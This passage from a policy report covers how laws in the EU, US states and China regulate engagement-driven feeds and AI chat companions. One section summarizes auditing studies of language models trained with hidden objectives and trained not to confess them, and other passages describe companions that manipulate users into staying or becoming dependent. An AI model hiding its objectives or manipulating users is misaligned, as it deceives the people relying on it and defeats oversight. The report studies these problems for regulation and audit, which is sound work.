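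The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit, and it lets regulators demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic. Auditors assess whether the operator has met its duties under the act, such as describing the main ranking parameters in plain language. An operator could describe those parameters accurately and still use time spent to decide which changes to launch. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning from other researchers that, without concrete methods, such audits may turn into "audit-washing".

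Vetted researchers can request non-public data under the same act, possibly including source code, but platforms may resist providing it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to data.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors of chatbots face the same question of access, and researchers have studied it by training models with hidden objectives. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting their mistakes, and challenged four teams to discover this. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't separate the effect of access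 from that team's skill or luck. It also can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both.

In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

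| What the agent could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals was of limited help. Tools that used it raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the versions that were easiest to audit. On those with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points, partly because they led the agent to investigate false leads. A more capable agent might use them better. The most successful tool did not need the internals, but it required sending the model raw text without the usual chat format, which companion apps don't normally allow.

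The results are fairly encouraging for audits of chat companions. Through ordinary chat, the agent reliably found two of the behaviours, flattering the user and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. It rarely found a behaviour aimed at one group, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two versions with the weaker training against confessing. An auditor looking for manipulation of a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, would similarly have to know or guess which users to imitate.

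But even a correct finding identifies a behaviour, not its cause, which was also a limit of the audit of companions' farewells.

### Inspecting objectives, testing behaviour and measuring outcomes

These methods answer different questions, and each copes differently with updates.

| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | Effect of frequent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the objective | Code, live settings, training data, launch records | What the operator rewards | Any change in the four places can make the finding obsolete |
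| Testing behaviour | Test accounts or direct access to the model | Whether the system does something specific in the situations tested | Testers must repeat the test on each version, but can automate it |
| Measuring outcomes | Users' records or surveys, and a comparison group | Whether users are better or worse off | Several versions may come and go during one study |

The evidence mostly supports the prediction that a rule on objectives needs a way to inspect them, because outsiders can't reliably infer an objective from behaviour and even published code left out the most informative parts. A rule on behaviour is easier to enforce. For example, a regulator can check a ban on manipulative farewells by saying goodbye to a chat companion 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without needing to know why it tries to keep users from leaving.

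Nevada's requirement to approve each modification would not work for feeds, because an operator that runs 10,000 experiments a year starts about 27 a day. Even published settings change quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on X's code, reports that the weight on the chance that a user is "not interested" in a post changed in four steps from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Mick also found new code that gives a post no points for expected replies if X has labelled it as fishing for replies, but the last switch that would activate it was not public.

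Reading the code is becoming easier. Mick goes through every release with Anthropic's model Claude, and Bekavac and Mayer used Claude to trace references between files. They want platforms to disclose the live values of their settings, mark which code is running and publish updates as the live system changes. Because a language model may label the same post differently if run again, auditors would also need the original labels.

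A regulator could combine these records with the software signature. The operator would store each version of its weights and models with a dated signature, along with the predictions behind a sample of feeds. An inspector could then pick past days at random and check whether the stored weights and models reproduce the order of posts users saw.

This would not work for launch metrics and staff targets, because they are decisions rather than files. Nevada's sworn statement is a better model for them. If an executive had to declare, under penalty of perjury, which measures the company uses to decide launches and bonuses, they would take a personal risk by leaving one out, since a leak or a lawsuit could later expose the omission.

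## What current and proposed laws regulate

Few lawmakers have tried to control what a feed or chatbot optimizes. Most laws restrict particular features, limit what a chatbot may write, or give operators duties towards their users. The table sorts the main provisions by target. An input signal is data that a system uses to choose what to show or write, such as watch time or past conversations. A rule on outputs covers what a chatbot writes, regardless of the cause.

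| Law or proposal | Provision | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act | Minors' feeds give most weight to stated preferences and ignore implicit signals by default | Objective or input signal | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | No autoplay or streaks for minors | Feature | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | No simulated relationships likely to make minors emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Feature and output | Proposed September 2026 |
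| EU KIDS Act | No reuse of a minor's past chats by default, except for safety | Input signal | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Chatbot providers assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards | Operator duty | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Limits on addictive features | Feature | Proposed November 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Switches for users | User control | Proposed November 2026 |
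| EU Digital Services Act | Proportionate measures to keep minors safe | Operator duty | In application since 2024 |
| Twelve US state companion laws | Users learn that they are talking to an AI | Output | Three in effect, nine from 2027 |
| Twelve US state companion laws | Operators detect suicidal statements and refer users to help | Operator duty | Three in effect, nine from 2027 |
| Most of those state laws | Reasonable measures against manipulating minors or rewarding them for use | Feature and output | Mostly from 2027 |
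| Connecticut's companion law | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Output | From 2027 |
| California's SB 976 | A parent's consent before a minor gets a feed personalized from the minor's data | Input signal and user control | Passed in 2024 |
| US bill H.R. 6253 | Minors learn which engagement measures a feed optimizes | Objective (disclosure only) | Bill |
| US Kids Off Social Media Act | No recommendation systems for under-17s | Feature | Bill |
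| China's recommendation rules | No algorithms that induce addiction | Objective | In force since March 2022 |
| China's recommendation rules | An option to turn off personalized recommendations | User control | In force since March 2022 |
| China's draft on humanlike AI | No chatbots designed with the goal of inducing dependence | Objective | Draft published December 2025 |

### Minors' feeds under the KIDS Act

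The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the draft deals almost entirely with the design of services, and that the minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, which news reports focused on, is a small part of it.

The age limit depends on a platform's design. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists five features that trigger it, including recommendations that profile users and interfaces that allow uninterrupted consumption. A platform with none of the five would be exempt, which gives operators a commercial reason to drop them. That incentive is probably weak, because a platform that dropped only four would still be covered, and Dreyer points out that every large platform has at least one.

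Parents could open restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day. The limit applies to each service separately, so a child with accounts on three services could use them for three hours a day.

In feeds for users under 18, Article 10 would require operators to give "primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly and, by default, to turn off recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals. Operators would also have to evaluate these feeds with measures of quality, safety and mental health. The EU's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which are not binding, already distinguish stated preferences from implicit signals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, calls them the first regulatory framework to do so.

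This provision comes closest in EU law to regulating a feed's objective. It covers the ranking formula, but the obligations Rijo lists do not mention the metrics operators use to decide what to launch or the targets managers set for staff. An operator could rank videos by stated preferences, test a hundred ways of asking for those preferences, and keep the one that produced the longest sessions. The duty to measure mental health would help expose the harm, but it does not specify how much weight operators must give the results when they conflict with engagement.

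A regulator would also do better to define "primary weight" by how much each signal changes the ranking than by its multiplier in the formula. Suppose a teenager turns implicit signals back on, and the feed then ranks videos by adding three times a stated-preference score to an engagement score. If the candidate videos' stated-preference scores fall between 0.5 and 0.6, those scores can separate two videos by at most 0.3 points, while engagement scores that range from 0 to 1 can separate them by a full point. Engagement would then determine most of the order, despite having a third of the stated-preference score's weight.

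Even with implicit signals off, operators would have a practical problem, because they usually predict survey answers from behaviour. If a model uses a girl's watch history to predict what she would say she wants, the regulator has to decide whether the prediction counts as a stated preference or an implicit signal. Treating it as an implicit signal would leave the feed with little information about her, while treating it as a stated preference would let watch time influence the feed again.

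The Commission is gathering comments on the proposal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree before it becomes law.

### Emotional dependency and a chatbot's memory

The age limit does not cover chatbots, although many young children use them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, and 14% of users that age said they confided in it.

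Article 14 instead regulates how AI companions and general chatbots treat minors. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh reads the text more narrowly, as allowing companionship but not designs that turn it into dependency. Providers would need to know which reading is right before deciding how warm a chatbot may be.

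Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address training, which can produce the constant empathy and agreement that make a chatbot feel like a friend. A regulator can still test a chatbot for banned behaviour, such as begging a child to stay, whatever caused it, so the gap is less serious.

But dependence is harder to observe than a chatbot's plea for a user to stay. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment to warm chatbots grew over a month, and each message may look harmless. Training a chatbot to increase return visits could also produce ways of encouraging dependence that no tester had thought to look for. A separate ban on training chatbots with rewards for minors' return visits would remove one cause of the problem, though inspectors would need training records to enforce it.

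Monitoring after launch could catch effects that develop slowly, but Article 14 exempts micro and small enterprises from it. EU law usually counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. A company with 30 employees can still reach many children with a companion app.

The rule on memory would, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, because remembering them makes the relationship feel continuous and builds up sensitive data. Roeingh objects that memory can also protect a child. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts one day and makes a vague remark about giving up the next, a chatbot that can't use the first conversation may treat the remark as ordinary tiredness.

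Article 14 allows reuse where safety requires it, which addresses much of this objection. But an operator could use this exception to keep every conversation in case it later proved relevant to safety. The operator could instead store only a short record that the child had mentioned suicide. This would preserve the warning without the details, such as favourite songs and old arguments, that make a companion seem to know someone.

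Replika's users grieved when their companions changed overnight, and teenagers might feel similar distress if their companions stopped remembering them on the day the law took effect. A few weeks' notice before the change would probably help.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the meaning of "addictive"

The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, covers adults as well as children. It would replace an EU directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules on addictive design, deceptive interfaces and influencer marketing, among other practices. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

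The Digital Fairness Act's definition covers features that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use. A 2024 US House version of the Kids Online Safety Act used a broader test, defining design features as those that "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of minors". Its examples include infinite scrolling, notifications and personalized recommendation systems.

The American test is easier to apply, since an operator's own experiments show whether a feature increases use. But it would also cover a feature that kept people longer by making a service more useful. The European test is meant to separate such features from ones that are simply hard to stop using, but it requires someone to decide how much use is excessive. A court could reasonably start by asking whether users regret the time they spend or have tried to reduce it.

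The proposal's user switches leave part of the decision to each person. It also includes an anti-circumvention rule, which seems worth having because Betfred offered £500 bets over the counter after Britain's stake cut. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that, under a separate power, the Commission could add deceptive interface patterns to a blacklist without waiting for new legislation, so a trick that nobody anticipated need not stay legal for years.

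For widespread breaches, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, Meta's maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or seven times its average annual payment under its settlement with the American states. A fine of that size could change what an operator finds profitable, but only if the operator expects the Commission to impose it.

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That is about €30 per EU resident, and it covers the whole package, not just addictive design. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which leaves little time for companies that have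 to redesign their interfaces.

### What the EU already enforces

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, because Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security. The Commission's guidelines explaining this short provision run to more than 60 pages (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

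The act's ban on manipulative interfaces has larger gaps. It covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under older consumer and data protection law, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The new ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, which should include companion apps that are not platforms.

The Commission's quickest success was over a single feature, the rewards programme in TikTok Lite. Users of the app earned points for watching videos and inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in April 2024. 105 days later, TikTok agreed to withdraw the new programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. It left its main feed unchanged.

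Action against the feed itself has been slower. In February 2026, two years after proceedings began, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. Such a finding lets the company respond before any final decision. In July, EU officials demanded a "youth mode" to protect children from similar features (South China Morning Post, *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features*, 2026). Later that month, further findings against TikTok meant it could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue (Chen, *EU says TikTok hasn’t done enough to ensure minors' safety*, 2026).

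A general duty lets a regulator act against features that no statute lists, but the operator can argue for years about what the duty requires. A specific ban on autoplay for minors would leave much less to argue about.

### American laws on chat companions

American states have moved faster than Congress to regulate chat companions. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve state laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California passed more legislation later in September, and New York's governor signed another bill, S9051B, in October.

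All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to help. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

The conflict of interest that weakened gambling operators' duties of care affects these duties less. Referring a suicidal user to a hotline costs an operator little, and a death can lead to a lawsuit. Disclosure costs even less, but it may have little effect, since most people attached to a companion presumably already know it is software.

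Ten of the laws add protections for minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and "maximizing engagement". Tobey and colleagues give offering points or rewards as an example of maximizing engagement. An operator can quickly remove points and still use return visits to train its chatbot. Whether such training counts as maximizing engagement may depend on each law's wording and on the first enforcement cases.

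Most of the laws protect a minor only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. This gives operators a reason to avoid finding out. Colorado and Georgia require operators to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though in Georgia those efforts need only be proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

Connecticut has a stricter test, which bars an operator from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. An operator whose chatbot produces such an interaction in one conversation in 1,000 could argue under a reasonable-measures rule that it had done enough. In Connecticut, the chatbot would evidently be capable of the behaviour, and the dispute would be over whether the operator could have foreseen it.

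Behaviour this rare is hard to catch by testing. An inspector who held 200 test conversations with that chatbot would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet if 100,000 teenagers each had one conversation a day, about 100 would encounter the behaviour daily. The operator could find it in its own logs much sooner than an inspector could through tests. But a language model can produce almost anything in response to some prompt, so a court that read "capable" literally could end up banning every companion for minors. How far the rule reaches will depend largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

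A US Senate bill, S. 4199, describes frequent push notifications, unprompted messages and typing bubbles as manipulative features that risk emotional dependency. All three are design parameters, which a regulator could check from a test phone.

### Feeds and free speech in the United States

American rules on feeds restrict more, and so they face stronger constitutional challenges. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires operators to get a parent's consent before giving minors a feed personalized from their data. New York passed a similar law the same year. The Kids Off Social Media Act would ban recommendation systems for under-17s nationwide, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank that supports it.

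NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argues that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts as speech. The Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, comparing a feed that applies a platform's content standards to a newspaper's selection of articles. But the majority expressly left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that shows people whatever holds their attention may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that reflects an editorial view.

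In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of SB 976 stand, including the restriction on personalized feeds. It found that NetChoice had not shown the restriction to be unconstitutional across the board, so individual companies can still argue that their own feeds are expressive. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it singled out one kind of content. Meta later agreed in its settlement to hide like counts from teenagers, so states may be able to use settlements to obtain restrictions they can't impose by statute.

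The question is even less settled for chatbots. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida mother's case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the point. Rules on what a companion may write seem more vulnerable to legal challenge than rules on push notifications or session length, because they restrict words directly. A ban on training for engagement might also be easier to defend than a ban on affectionate replies, since it does not depend on what the chatbot says.

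The Congressional Research Service discusses possible First Amendment challenges to a federal package called the KIDS Act, which is separate from the European proposal of the same name. Another bill, H.R. 6253, relies on disclosure instead of restricting feeds. According to congress.wiki's *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act*, it would require operators to tell minors which engagement measures a recommender system optimizes, and to give them by default a feed that relies less on inferred personal data. Few 14-year-olds would act on such a notice, but researchers and journalists could use it. The bill's exception for trade secrets might let operators withhold the most useful details.

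### China's bans on addictive goals

China has the most direct rules on objectives. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid operators from setting up algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Operators must also review their models regularly and let users turn off personalized recommendations. Certain operators must register their algorithms with the state, which gives the regulator a starting point for inspections.

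In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI. Under the draft, providers could not design their systems with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A chatbot would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct someone who wanted to leave. The rule against obstruction would cover both the clingy replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found and the friendlier tactic that kept people longest.

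A ban on addictive goals may prohibit very little if regulators apply it literally, because hardly any company writes down that it wants to addict people. Company documents are more likely to mention retention, which an operator can also pursue by making a better product. Regulators can enforce the ban only if they treat some measurable target, such as late-night use by minors, as evidence of the forbidden goal.

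A ban on goals also misses unintended effects. The celebrity bedtime reminders on a Chinese video app were meant to counter addiction, so only a test of their results could have revealed the problem.

### Does "addictive design" exist?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that receives money from technology companies, argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also argues that a test of "excessive" use could apply equally to books and television.

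The first point is correct. The World Health Organization recognizes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but not social media addiction. The evidence on individual features is also thin. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited an expert report that named infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendation algorithms and notifications as harmful, according to SiliconANGLE's *EU paves way for banning social media for children*. The figures SiliconANGLE gives from the report cover how long children spend on social media and how many have difficulties, so they can't isolate the effect of any one feature. The randomized feed experiments have not found that changing the ranking improves general wellbeing.

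But consumer law doesn't normally require a diagnosis. A trader can mislead a healthy customer, and a feature can keep people in an app after they have tried to leave without making them ill. Farewell hooks did this in an experiment, but such evidence isn't enough to call a feature "addictive". A law against features that hold users against their stated wishes would be easier to defend on the evidence. It would also answer the objection about books, because books don't adjust themselves to keep a particular reader up.

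Campaigners such as Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, argue that the Digital Fairness Act asks too little of operators and still leaves too much of the work to users. Few people changed the default in Instagram's test of hidden like counts, which supports this objection if features start switched on. A rule requiring protective defaults would be much stronger.

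EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) says the law should change the business model as well as the interface, much as Albert and colleagues want it to address the root cause. Article 12 of the proposal would limit one source of revenue by banning traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors. Operators could still sell other advertisements shown to those minors.

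### Too early to evaluate

Only China's rules ban an addictive objective outright. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would come fairly close by controlling which signals a minor's feed may use. SB 976 restricts personalization, which removes much of what an engagement objective needs to work. H.R. 6253 would require operators to disclose the objective but not to change it. The state laws on chat companions might cover objectives if courts read the phrase "maximizing engagement" to include training.

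China's recommendation rules have been in force long enough to study, but they apply to the whole country at once, so researchers lack an obvious comparison group. China's limits on children's gaming are better studied, but they regulate playing time rather than what a system is built to maximize. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act has applied since 2024, but operators have had detailed guidance only since July 2025. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate that guidance this year. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, too recently for there to be much evidence on whether users are better off.

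The nine state laws due in 2027 offer a better opportunity. Researchers could compare teenagers in Oregon or Georgia with similar teenagers in states without such a law, as researchers in Finland compared neighbouring regions when gambling machines closed. They would need to collect data on companion use and wellbeing before the laws take effect. The comparison would fail if operators made the same changes in every state to avoid running several versions, though the laws would then protect many more people than the states intended.
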